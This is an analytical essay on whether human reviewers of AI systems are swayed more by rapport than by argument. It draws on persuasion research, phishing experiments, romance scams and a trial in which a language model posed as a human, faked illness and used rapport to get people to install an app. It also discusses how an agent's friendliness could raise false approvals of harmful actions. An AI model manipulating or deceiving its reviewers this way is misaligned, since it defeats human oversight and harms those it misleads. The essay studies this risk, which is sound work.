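# Do human reviewers yield to rapport more than to argument?

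## What the claim means and how it could be tested

In human review of AI, a person reads what an AI system has written or proposes to do, then approves, rejects or scores it before it takes effect. Developers and employers rely on these reviewers to train models, catch mistakes and stop harmful actions. A common worry is that a friendly manner, a long acquaintance or a sad story sways reviewers more than a reasoned argument does. If that were true, an AI system, or a person using one, could get bad work approved by being pleasant.

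Several of the strongest studies are evidence against the claim. Much of the disagreement arises because studies use the same name for different things and measure different outcomes.

### Who the reviewers are

Reviewers do different jobs. Raters compare or score a model's answers, and developers use the scores in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. Professionals such as consultants, doctors and programmers use a model's drafts in their own work, and check them first because they are accountable for the result. Approvers supervise agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or spending money. The agent stops before certain steps so that the approver can allow or refuse them.

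A rater may see an answer once, with no stake in it and no history with the model, which leaves very little room for a relationship. An approver may work with the same agent for months and could develop one, so a finding about raters may not hold for approvers, or the reverse.

### Rapport, warmth, sympathy and argument

The researchers who use the word "rapport" most study how police and intelligence officers question people, and even they don't agree on what it means. Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022), in *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*, collected 228 publications that discuss rapport in such interviews. Only 32 defined it, and they gave 22 different definitions. The most common attribute, which appears in 15 of the 22, is something positive in the interaction, such as warmth, harmony or expressions of sympathy. Nine definitions mention something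 mutual, such as shared understanding, seven mention communication, five trust and two respect.

Seven of the definitions also make success part of what rapport means. The US Army's field manual, for example, defines rapport by the source's confidence in the interviewer and willingness to cooperate, and says it may be based on friendliness, mutual gain or even fear. Under that definition, the statement "rapport makes people cooperate" cannot be false. The claim about reviewers could not be false either if "rapport" meant whatever got the reviewer to say yes.

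Neequaye and Mac Giolla propose that researchers define rapport as the quality of the interaction and then study its attributes one by one. Studying the attributes separately is good advice, but the definition is too broad for the question here. A clear explanation also improves an interaction, so argument would count as part of rapport.

These terms are more useful when defined narrowly. Rapport here means a feeling of trust, attention and ease that develops between two parties over an exchange. Warmth is friendliness in how a message is expressed, such as praise or a greeting, and may or may not produce rapport. Sympathy is concern for someone's feelings or plight that makes one want to help or spare them. Argument means reasons and evidence offered for a conclusion, whether or not they are true.

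Suppose a coding agent asks an engineer for permission to delete a folder of old backups. The agent makes an argument if it reports that the files duplicate a newer set and that the disk is nearly full. It shows warmth if it thanks the engineer for a quick reply that morning. It appeals to sympathy if it mentions that a colleague has been up all night and could go home once the disk is clear, though this is also partly a reason. Rapport would be what the engineer feels after three weeks of working easily with this agent.

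Rapport is the hardest of these to isolate, because three weeks of good requests are also evidence that the next request is good. An engineer who then reviews less carefully may be responding to rapport, to the track record, or to both.

### When the speaker matters and when the argument does

By the 1970s, psychologists had found contradictory results on whether people are persuaded by the speaker or by what the speaker says. Expert speakers persuaded people in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally backfired. Two theories offered a similar explanation, that the answer depends on how hard the listener is thinking.

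The first is the elaboration likelihood model, from Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). "Elaboration" means careful thought about the arguments in a message, and it ranges from none at all to scrutiny of every point. How much someone elaborates depends on motivation, such as whether the matter affects them or is their responsibility, and on ability, such as whether they know enough or are distracted. When both are high, persuasion takes the "central route" and depends on the quality of the arguments. When either is low, it takes the "peripheral route", and simple cues such as an attractive or expert speaker have more influence. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that opinions formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better.

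The heuristic-systematic model, developed by the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken, adds an account of when people stop thinking. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) explain in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that people want to reach enough confidence in a judgment with as little effort as possible. They start with simple rules ("experts know best", "consensus implies correctness"). If these leave them less confident than they want to be, and they have the time and knowledge, they examine the arguments. Anything that lowers a person's confidence, or raises the confidence they want, therefore leads to more careful thinking. On this account, an approver who already trusts an agent would check less, because they are already nearly as confident as they want to be.

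The two modes can also work together. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1994 experiment in which Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran had people read about a new telephone answering machine. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a Kmart promotional pamphlet, and its arguments were strong, weak or mixed. People who thought their opinion hardly mattered relied on the source and ignored the arguments. People who thought it mattered a great deal relied on the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak, and the source had an additional effect only when it agreed with the arguments. When the arguments were mixed, though, the source influenced how even these careful readers thought about the product. This last result is troubling for review because the cases that reach a human are often unclear.

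Careful thinking also fails to protect people who have an aim other than accuracy. Chaiken and Ledgerwood list two such aims: defending a view one already holds and getting along with someone. In a 1996 study by Chen and colleagues, participants expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. Those primed to think about getting along moved toward the partner's opinion much more than those primed to think about accuracy, although both groups listed the same number of thoughts on the issue. Rapport could plausibly work the same way, biasing how reviewers check without changing how much they check.

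Researchers disagree somewhat about how separate the two modes are. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the elaboration model as treating its two routes as mutually exclusive, but Petty and Cacioppo make the milder claim that cues become *relatively* less important as scrutiny increases. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division and argue for one process. Their view fits the example of the engineer with the backups fairly well, since a trusted source is also a kind of evidence.

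### Chaiken's experiments

The best-known early test is Chaiken (1980), *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. In the first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature. The administrator then gave either two or six arguments for an unpopular position, which was either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. Half the students expected to discuss that topic at a later session (high involvement), and the rest expected to discuss a different one (low involvement). The analysis covered 183 students and measured a change in belief, as movement toward the administrator's position on a 15-point scale.

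| Involvement | Speaker | Six arguments | Two arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Likeable | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| High | Unlikeable | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Low | Likeable | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| Low | Unlikeable | 1.41 | 0.95 |

The number of arguments made a significant difference among high-involvement students, but the speaker's likeability did not. Among low-involvement students, only likeability made a significant difference. About ten days later, an experimenter telephoned all the students under the pretext of a campus survey. The high-involvement students' opinions had held steady, but among low-involvement students who had read the likeable speaker, the average opinion shift had fallen from 2.59 to 1.65.

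Textbooks repeat this result, but it is weaker than it sounds. To show that involvement changes what persuades people, the effects of likeability and of the extra arguments must each differ reliably between the two groups. Neither difference was significant (p = .25 and .24). Averaged over both groups, likeability moved opinion almost as much as the extra arguments did (about 1.0 point versus 1.2). The table also shows that the arguments' effect among involved students came almost entirely from the unlikeable speaker, while the likeable speaker did nearly as well with two arguments as with six. That pattern was only marginally significant, but it is the most worrying one for reviewers because it suggests that liking can make up for a thin case even when the reader cares.

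The experiment also did not isolate liking, and Chaiken warns against attributing the result to liking alone. Students rated the likeable administrator as more expert, sincere, trustworthy and unbiased too. Among the less involved students, perceived expertise predicted how much their opinions changed, while attractiveness did not.

The second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave a clearer interaction. When the trimester plan would start too late to affect them, students' opinions moved 4.68 points for a likeable speaker with one argument and 2.18 for an unlikeable speaker with five. When it would start soon, the order reversed (2.78 against 3.73), though that gap was not significant by itself. Chaiken did not test a likeable speaker with five arguments or an unlikeable speaker with one, so the experiment cannot show how much likeability and the number of arguments each contributed.

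### Later tests, including one with a language model

The number of arguments is also a doubtful measure of argument, since Petty and Cacioppo list it among the peripheral cues. A reader can be impressed by a long list without weighing the arguments on it. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, varied the quality of the arguments instead. They showed 160 students a magazine advertisement for a made-up disposable razor, with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or by ordinary citizens. Some students expected to choose a razor to take home afterward, and the rest expected to choose another kind of product. Each of the eight combinations had 20 students. Argument quality mattered more to the students who expected to choose a razor, and the endorsers mattered more to the others.

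In an earlier study by Petty and colleagues, which used a shampoo advertisement, the endorsers' good looks unexpectedly had as much effect at high involvement as at low. The researchers later suggested that people had treated the endorsers' hair as evidence for the shampoo. Although this explanation was post hoc, it shows how easily a cue can also serve as an argument.

Replications have had mixed results. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated, with 2,365 participants, a classic study from the elaboration model, which had found that argument strength matters more to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Strong arguments still persuaded more than weak ones, though by far less than in the original, and the effect did not depend significantly on how much people enjoyed effortful thinking (p = .72). The commentary *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) recounts that Luttrell, Petty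 and Xu then revised the procedure and found evidence for the original pattern. The finding that better arguments persuade more is therefore better established than findings about who attends to them and when.

Large language models have made it cheap to test such theories on thousands of people. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to try to change participants' views in two experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on how far teachers should bring their political views into the classroom (1,819). Participants got a single message, either generic or tailored to their background, a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case, or a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, the model asked about the person's experiences and reflected the answers back, and was instructed not to introduce new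 arguments. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

Based on the theory, the researchers expected conversation to be more persuasive because it should make people think harder about the issue, and they expected the motivational interview to be the most persuasive. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the arguing conversation, although the study could detect differences of 2 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

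Some researchers on police interviewing use motivational interviewing to build rapport, which makes it the approach closest to rapport in this study. It did worst, but it also used no arguments, and six turns with a chatbot leave little time to build rapport. Argyle and colleagues leave open the possibility that a personal bond or repeated contact would change the result. They measured opinions and stated voting intentions, and no participant had to approve anything.

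### Belief, disclosure, compliance and approval

Studies of influence measure several outcomes, including belief change, disclosure and compliance. Chaiken and Argyle's team recorded changes in belief. Disclosure is giving information one could have withheld, which is what a police interviewer wants. Compliance is doing what one is asked, whether or not one believes the reasons. An employee who clicks a link in an email has complied, but may have had no opinion about it.

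Approval resembles compliance, since the reviewer grants a request, but a reviewer's job also includes refusing. A persuasion study usually has no wrong answer and measures only how far people are persuaded. In review, some requests should be approved and others rejected, and approving one that should be rejected is a false approval. Evidence about belief, disclosure or compliance can suggest what might happen to approvals but cannot establish it. A reviewer might privately doubt an agent's plan and approve it to avoid friction, or like the agent very much and still refuse.

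### What a fair test needs

In ordinary life, rapport and argument occur together. A trusted colleague tends to give good reasons, and a skilled swindler offers both affection and a plausible story. Observing that people yield to such a person does not show whether rapport or argument persuaded them. An experimenter has to vary the two separately, so that some reviewers see a strong case put warmly, some a strong case put coldly, and others a weak case put in each manner. Comparing warm and cold versions of the same case measures the effect of warmth, and comparing strong and weak cases put in the same manner measures the effect of argument. The four combinations also show whether warmth has more effect when the case is weak.

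Prior opinion can outweigh the effects of both rapport and argument. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's existing beliefs about a political topic mattered more than the quality of the arguments. Choosing a topic on which participants have no settled view avoids much of this problem. A 2026 experiment about a flood barrier used a suitable design, varying warmth while keeping the arguments the same.

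Another difficulty, which no design removes entirely, is that whether rapport has more effect than argument depends on how much of each is tested. Chaiken's study of students compared praise with insult, and six arguments with two. The result could have been different if the insult had been milder or the longer message had contained ten arguments. A finding that rapport beats argument is always about the particular amounts compared, and it is informative only if both amounts are realistic for the job in question.

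### Diagnosticity

Even a fair test of persuasion doesn't measure whether the reviewer was right. A reviewer who yields to false arguments is no safer than one who yields to rapport. Chaiken noted that relying on simple rules may lead people both to accept conclusions they should reject and to reject ones they should accept.

Diagnosticity captures this. It is how much more often a response occurs when it is right than when it is wrong, as a ratio of the two rates. For approvals:

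diagnosticity = approval rate for harmless actions ÷ approval rate for harmful actions

A reviewer who approves everything scores 1, and the approvals carry no information.

A hypothetical reviewer sees 1,000 proposed actions, of which 50 are harmful. The reviewer approves 95% of the harmless actions and 10% of the harmful ones, so diagnosticity is 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5, and 5 harmful actions get through. If the agent becomes friendlier and this raises the two rates to 97% and 20%, diagnosticity falls to 97 ÷ 20, or about 4.9, and false approvals double to 10.

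Someone watching the totals would hardly notice the change, since the overall approval rate rises only from about 91% to 93%. The share of correct decisions also rises, from 94.75% to 96.15%, because the reviewer wrongly refuses 19 fewer harmless actions and wrongly approves only 5 more harmful ones. The friendlier agent has therefore made review worse only if one false approval does more damage than about four needless refusals. That is plausible when the approved action deletes a database, but less so when it produces a clumsy paragraph.

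The ratio can mislead on its own. A reviewer who approves 1% of harmless actions and 0.1% of harmful ones has a ratio of 10, better than the reviewer in the example, but blocks nearly all useful work. A study has to report both rates, so it must include actions that the experimenters know to be harmful.

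## Phishing emails: liking against authority and urgency

Phishing means sending messages under a false identity to get people to do something that harms them, such as opening a malicious file or typing a password into a fake website. Most phishing emails go out in bulk, but in spear phishing the sender writes to one person or a small group and mentions details of their work or interests.

Phishing experiments help answer the question about reviewers because most of them measure what people do. Researchers send imitation phishing emails to people who don't know about the test, then count how many click the link or hand over a password. A click resembles a reviewer's false approval because the recipient has complied with a request they should have refused.

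### Cialdini's six principles

Most researchers who compare phishing emails sort them by six principles that the psychologist Robert Cialdini identified as making people more likely to agree to a request. The example emails below are invented.

| Principle | Why people comply | Example email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The request seems to come from someone with power or expertise | "The IT director requires all staff to confirm their passwords." |
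| Liking | They like the person asking, or feel they know them | "Hi Sam, fellow coffee addict here! I made a silly quiz for the office." |
| Reciprocity | They want to return a favor | "Enjoy this free gift card, and please fill in our short survey." |
| Scarcity | They value what is rare or about to run out | "Only 20 parking permits are left, and the offer closes tonight." |
| Social proof | Other people have already complied | "More than 400 of your colleagues have registered." |
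| Consistency | They want to act in line with what they did or said before | "You joined last year's charity run, so please confirm your place again." |

Of Cialdini's six principles of influence, liking is the closest to warmth. Urgency is not one of the six, though researchers often treat a deadline as a form of scarcity, which is. Sympathy is not on the list either, so this research provides little evidence about it.

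Scammers use some persuasion techniques much more than others. In *Lumen* (Shi, Silva and colleagues, 2021), trained students labeled the techniques in 460 real phishing emails and found scarcity in 65% of them. The phishing emails also had a more positive tone, on average, than the news articles and political advertisements in the same collection. These patterns show what scammers believe works, or what is easy to write, but not what gets people to click.

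### How often people click

Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, combined results from 48 papers. Across 145 measurements, an average of 21% of recipients did what the email asked (95% confidence interval 19% to 24%). About 24% clicked when asked to click and 21% gave a password when asked for one, but only 2% ran a program when asked to.

Rates varied widely around the average, from 4% to 68% across the kinds of experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén distinguished, and chance explained almost none of the differences between studies. Large workplace programs tend to report lower rates. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found a click rate of 12.5% in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, which analyzed 17 simulated campaigns that a research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020.

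A low click rate doesn't show that most people saw through the email, because many may never have opened it. In the campaigns for which Hydari and colleagues had data on opening, only 35% of the emails were opened. Only five of the 48 papers in the meta-analysis checked whether recipients had read the message. Reviewers, by contrast, have to give an answer, so the click rates can't be applied directly to review. Comparisons between emails are more informative.

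### Experiments that rank the principles

Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) report the result most favorable to liking in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*. They sent phishing messages using different principles of influence to more than 2,600 people. Liking drew the highest response rate and authority the lowest.

However, liking only slightly outperformed scarcity. Sommestad and Karlzén report rates of 10.3% for the friendly content and 9.1% for content that stressed scarcity and swift action. This gap of 1.2 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance, even if each message had gone to half of the participants. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that friendly emails outperform authoritative ones than that they outperform urgent ones.

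Wright and colleagues explain the pattern partly by the finding that people were more vulnerable to techniques that left them feeling free to decide. A lighthearted invitation preserves that feeling, unlike an order from a superior, so liking may have worked well for a reason that has little to do with affection for the sender.

People in the experiment were also less vulnerable to techniques that relied on a made-up shared past. These techniques were the closest the experiment came to testing rapport. An email might thank the recipient for a favor or remind them of a promise, but the recipient can check either claim against memory. The sender is only pretending to have a relationship with the recipient, which is not the same as having one.

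Other researchers have found authority much stronger. In a 2015 field experiment by Halevi and colleagues, authority was the most influential technique, the opposite of Wright's result. In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) rated nine simulated spear-phishing emails for authority and urgency cues. About 62,000 employees had received the emails over six weeks. Employees were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues, and authority mattered more than urgency. The study did not include liking in the comparison.

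Even the relative effectiveness of authority and urgency is unsettled. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* cites a 2020 study by De Bona and Paci in which urgency drew more responses than authority.

### Younger and older internet users

Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, tested whether the most effective persuasion principle depends on the recipient's age. They recruited 100 adults aged 18 to 37 and 58 aged 62 to 89, supposedly for a study of internet use. Each participant installed a browser plug-in that recorded the sites they visited, then received one spear-phishing email a day for 21 days. The researchers varied the principle each email used and the area of life it concerned, such as health, money or the law.

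Younger adults were most susceptible to scarcity and older adults to reciprocity, while authority worked on both groups. TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails* (2020), based on an interview with Oliveira, describes some of the emails. An authority email reported a parking violation, with a date, time and street, and asked the recipient to follow a link to pay or contest the fine. A scarcity email offered a discount on the next electric bill to anyone who completed a survey within three days.

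The study provides little evidence about liking. The team's poster lists six principles and omits liking, while TED's account lists seven, including liking, and describes the emails as covering them all. Neither reports liking as the most effective principle for either age group.

The rankings also rest on few clicks. Over the three weeks, 43% of participants (about 68 people) clicked at least once and 11.9% (about 19) clicked more than once, so about 49 clicked exactly once. Unless the other 19 clicked very often, the comparison of principles across two age groups depends on perhaps a hundred clicks out of more than 3,300 emails.

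A more robust finding is that people judged their own vulnerability poorly. On the last day, participants rated how likely they would be to click on 21 new phishing emails, on a scale from 1 to 5. Younger adults averaged 2.30 and older adults 1.96, although older women had been the most susceptible group in practice. Asking people how they would respond to a suspicious request is thus a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (Lin, Rocha and colleagues, 2019) also reports that younger participants clicked less over the weeks, but older participants did not improve.

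### Telling genuine emails from false ones

Most field experiments contain only emails that people should refuse, so they can't measure diagnosticity. *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) could measure it because it included genuine emails. In this laboratory study, 121 students at an Australian university saw 12 emails: four genuine, four ordinary phishing and four spear-phishing. The spear-phishing emails were built like the genuine ones except for where the link led. Within each type, one email used authority, one used scarcity, one used social proof and one used no tactic. Students rated whether it was okay to click the link, so the study measured their beliefs about safety.

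The students judged the link safe in 77% of genuine emails, 71% of spear-phishing emails and 37% of ordinary phishing emails. If "safe" counts as an approval, diagnosticity was 77 ÷ 37, or about 2.1, for ordinary phishing. For spear phishing it was 77 ÷ 71, or about 1.1, which is barely better than approving everything. The students could have checked, because the researchers had told them that hovering over a link would show its destination. Almost half never marked a spear-phishing link as unsafe.

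Students rated authority emails as safer than those using scarcity or social proof, and they could not distinguish spear-phishing emails that used authority from genuine ones. But authority emails were not rated significantly safer than emails with no persuasion tactic. Among the ordinary phishing emails, the one with no tactic received the highest safety rating, which suggests that obvious persuasion can put people on guard.

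Butavicius and colleagues left liking, reciprocity and consistency out of their study because these depend more on a mutual, recurring relationship, which a student in a laboratory doesn't have with the sender of an email.

### Lawall's analysis of 300 samples

A more recent study, *Quantifying Persuasion* (Lawall, 2025), appears to support liking. It analyzed 300 phishing samples covering ten types of attack. Liking and authority were the best predictors of whether an attack succeeded. Scarcity was the most common principle but did not significantly predict success.

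This result agrees with Wright and colleagues about liking and contradicts them about authority. It is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because samples that differ in their use of liking can differ in many other ways. A scammer who writes a convincingly friendly message may also choose the target more carefully, copy the right logo and avoid spelling mistakes. Some of the effect of that extra work would then appear in the regression as an effect of liking. The samples also cover ten types of attack, with only about 30 per type on average, which limits how well the analysis can separate the effect of a persuasion principle from that of the type of attack.

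### Why the rankings disagree

The studies disagree partly because researchers put different things into a "liking" email. Wright's experiment used familiar and humorous content. Other researchers have counted a well-known brand name as liking, because people trust what they recognize. A joke may create warmth, but a familiar brand mainly suggests that the sender is legitimate, so the two could work for different reasons. A finding that liking beats authority might therefore show only that people click more often on a humorous email than on one that gives an order.

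The categories also overlap within a single email. In the 21-day study, one of the authority emails came from a supposed corrections official, who told the recipient that they were the emergency contact for someone in custody and had two days to get in touch with the prisoner. If someone clicked, authority, urgency or sympathy could have been responsible. The electricity discount email likewise combined a deadline with a financial reward. Even trained coders don't always agree on such labels. In the work by Shi and colleagues, agreement on the various categories ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

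A larger problem is that studies often use a single email to represent a whole principle. If an experimenter compares one authority email with one liking email, the two will also differ in topic, length, supposed sender and plausibility, and any of these could account for the result. Sending the emails to more people doesn't solve this. Williams and colleagues had 62,000 recipients, so they could estimate each email's click rate very precisely, but they had only nine emails from which to generalize about authority and urgency.

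The meta-analysis illustrates how much the choice of email matters. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén describe, 0.3% of recipients fell for a credit card scam and 37% for an email about course registration. The security company Cofense recorded a success rate of 4.4% for an online-order email in one quarter of 2018 and 18.4% in the next. Differences of that size could easily obscure the gap between liking and scarcity in Wright's experiment.

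Sommestad and Karlzén also compared pairs of emails that researchers had sent under otherwise similar conditions. The better pretext for the request multiplied the response rate by 5.9 on average. Adding an established tactic such as authority multiplied it by 2.6.

These two numbers are not fully comparable. For storylines, the meta-analysis labeled whichever email did better as the "better" one, so the ratio could never fall below 1, and chance differences pushed it upward. For tactics, the researchers knew beforehand which email contained the tactic. The tactics estimate also comes from only eight pairs, compared with 39 for storylines. The storyline probably matters a great deal, but these figures don't establish that it matters more than twice as much as the tactic.

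### Fit with the recipient's work

A phishing email works much better when its story matches what the recipient is already dealing with. In *User Context*, Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018) studied workplace phishing exercises over four and a half years and asked participants in the last three for feedback. One email was about a missed voice call, and people who really had missed a call found it more believable than people who knew they hadn't. When the premise fit their work, recipients focused on the compelling parts of the message and paid less attention to signs of deception.

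The same explanation fits several of the other results. Course registration is a good pretext for students, and an email about grades worked well on military cadets at the end of a semester. Authority may have worked well on the employees whom Williams and colleagues studied because instructions from senior managers are routine in a large organization. This last explanation is a guess, but *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* also suggests that differences in context could explain why success rates vary, and notes that earlier studies seldom controlled for context.

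*Many phish in the 𝒞* offers a theoretical account of why fit matters, in which recipients can decide in several ways, including by routine. An email that imitates the normal flow of work, with the right names and procedures, can trigger a habitual response before the recipient starts to deliberate. If recipients always weighed the costs and benefits of opening an email, a scammer could do little to improve the odds by changing the wording, because those costs and benefits would stay the same.

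This suggests that reviewers are more at risk from a request that looks ordinary than from a charming one. An approver who allows fifty file changes a day may allow the fifty-first because it looks like the others. Personality seems to be a weaker predictor. Most tests of recipients' characteristics in the meta-analysis found no significant effect or gave mixed results, and even agreeableness and willingness to trust others mostly did not predict who fell for phishing. However, Hydari and colleagues found that stable differences between employees explained most repeat clicking, so some people are more vulnerable than others, even though researchers have trouble identifying them from personality tests.

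### Missing arguments

These experiments compare social cues with one another. Almost none includes a condition in which the sender gives a reasoned argument, so they cannot show whether liking or authority influences people more than argument does.

The storyline comes closest to an argument. For example, an email saying that a student's course registration is incomplete gives a relevant, though false, reason to click. The large differences between storylines suggest that the stated reason matters a lot. But the storylines also differ in topic and familiarity, and the experimenters did not vary the reason separately from the tone. A fair test would vary the two separately, with several emails for each combination.

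Social cues should also work well in phishing. People go through their inboxes quickly, often while thinking about something else, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, that is when simple cues matter most. Butavicius and colleagues found that students who did better on a test of resisting impulsive answers were generally less likely to judge the fraudulent links safe. Reviewers whose job is to check requests have more reason to think carefully, so a friendly tone may well affect them less, although a reviewer rushing through hundreds of requests is much closer to the position of someone clearing an inbox.

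### Friendly emails and real relationships

A single email can feel warm and personal, but it is too brief to build rapport. The University at Buffalo's *Profitable phishing schemes slyly tinker with our heads, then rip us off* (2015) describes an experiment in which 68% of 125 undergraduates fell for an information-rich message designed to feel personal. Arun Vishwanath, who led the research, argues that a sense of "presence" lowers distrust and makes people evaluate a message less carefully. His claim is about how a message feels on first reading, as the students had no previous dealings with its sender.

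An email can also exploit an existing relationship by appearing to come from someone the recipient knows. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, 72% of recipients fell for such an email, compared with 16% when it appeared to come from a stranger. This 56-point gap is far larger than any difference between principles in Wright's experiment. Emails that invented a shared past, by contrast, did poorly in that experiment.

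Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate rapport. A friend's name is evidence that a link is safe, because most links from friends are, so a recipient might reasonably click without feeling any particular affection for the friend. The advantage was also reversed when Sommestad and Karlzén pooled all the studies they could classify. Emails from strangers had a higher success rate (36%) than emails from senders whom the recipient had reason to trust (20%). They attribute such surprises to differences between the studies, and the experiment is better evidence here because it compared friends with strangers directly. The supposed senders in both the experiment and the pooled studies spent no time winning the recipient's trust, whereas some scammers build a relationship for weeks or months before asking for anything.

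## Long acquaintance before a request: a romance-scam trial and a prison escape

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online, chats with them for weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Two prisoners in New York cultivated prison employees in a similar way before escaping in 2015. Both cases ended in compliance rather than a change of opinion, which makes them more relevant to review than most persuasion experiments. We can't tell how much rapport contributed in either case, because other influences were also at work and nobody has separated them.

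### How scammers divide the work

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance scams between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them forced into the work by traffickers. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

The scams have three stages. Operators first contact strangers in bulk, often with a text that seems to have reached a wrong number. They then build trust with those who reply by sending frequent personal messages from scripts and playbooks. Once a target trusts them, the operators hand the account to senior staff, who extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, though the paper's abstract presents this figure as a share of scam labor in general.

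The 87% measures how scammers spend their time, not what persuades victims. Chatting for weeks takes far more hours than asking for money, and the syndicates leave the asking to their most skilled people.

Operators also drop anyone who replies rarely, keeps expressing doubts or fails to form a bond. The people who receive the request are therefore unusually receptive, and their losses are weak evidence of how rapport would affect someone the scammer had not selected. An employer normally assigns reviewers to an AI system, so this filtering would matter only if the system, or a person using it, could choose which reviewer to ask.

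False evidence also helps persuade victims. Senior staff show them impressive gains on the platform and often let them withdraw small sums. A successful withdrawal gives victims good reason to think the platform is genuine. One victim reported refusing to invest for a long time and telling the scammer that it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologized for causing any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. In this case, rapport seems to have kept the conversation going after a refusal, which gave the scammer time to make an easier request.

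### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onward, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam in which a language model handled all the trust-building, partly because trafficked labor was still cheaper. The researchers therefore ran a trial to see whether a model could handle all of it.

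The researchers enrolled 32 people from a university community and its networks. Ten withdrew for lack of time or interest, which left 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other was a language model posing as one. Participants texted each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day.

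The human partners worked at the first author's university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the model's messages, and GPT-4o summarized each day's chat so that later messages could refer to it. Other software split long messages into short ones, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after long silences. The model had instructions to deny being an AI.

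The model and the human partners followed the same broad plan for building trust, but each had its own agenda. The model spent three days on light subjects such as food, work and childhood memories. On day 4 it pretended to be ill to gain sympathy. On day 5 it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on day 7 it asked the participant to download and review it. The human partners used a different pretext to recommend a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless.

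Participants then rated their trust in each partner on several five-point scales. The model's average was higher on all of them.

| Scale | Example of what participants rated | Effect size (r) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep a promise | 0.40 | .076 |
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.70 | .004 |
| Trust online | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | .085 |
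| Connection | Whether the chats made them feel less lonely | 0.54 | .020 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | .007 |

The model's advantage was clearest for emotional closeness. Reliableness is the kind of trust that would give a reviewer a sensible reason to check less, but the model's advantage there could have arisen by chance. One participant described the model as "a very good listener", and another called its company "almost addictive".

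Some participants had doubts. One asked whether their partner was using AI to answer, then accepted the explanation that he was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this mainly to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know what to look for. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so most participants must have noticed something that could have warned them.

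### The difference in compliance

The model got 46% of participants to install its app, and the human partners got 18%. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report neither the counts nor a statistical test. The percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people out of 22. With so few participants, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 27% to 65% for the model and 7% to 39% for the humans.

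Those separate intervals don't account for the same people having received both requests. The result of a proper test depends on how many participants complied with one partner but not the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, an exact test for paired data gives p = .03. If only three of them did, p rises to .07, and with no overlap it is .18. The difference is therefore suggestive, but whether it passes the usual threshold depends on the overlap, which the researchers did not publish.

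Even a reliable difference would have several possible explanations. Some people may prefer a productivity app to a puzzle app. The model had mentioned its app two days before asking, and its persona had supposedly worked on the app, so a request for a review made sense. Participants were being paid for the study and could have seen either partner's request as part of it.

Participants also wrote more to the model, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages even though the minimum time was the same for both partners. This extra contact could be how the model built rapport, since attention is part of rapport, but it also gave the model more opportunities to learn what would appeal to each person.

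The researchers compared average trust and compliance for each kind of partner, but did not report whether the participants who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed the app. The trust survey also came at the end of the week, so some participants may have rated a partner more highly because they had just done that partner a favor.

Most importantly for the claim about reviewers, no partner relied on argument alone. In a fair comparison, a stranger would have asked some participants to install the same app and given them good reasons to do so. The trial shows that a language model can build trust over a week and then get some people to do what it asks, but it does not show that rapport works better than argument. It also can't show whether rapport makes people less discerning, because installing a harmless app was not a mistake. Measuring that would have required including requests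 that participants ought to refuse.

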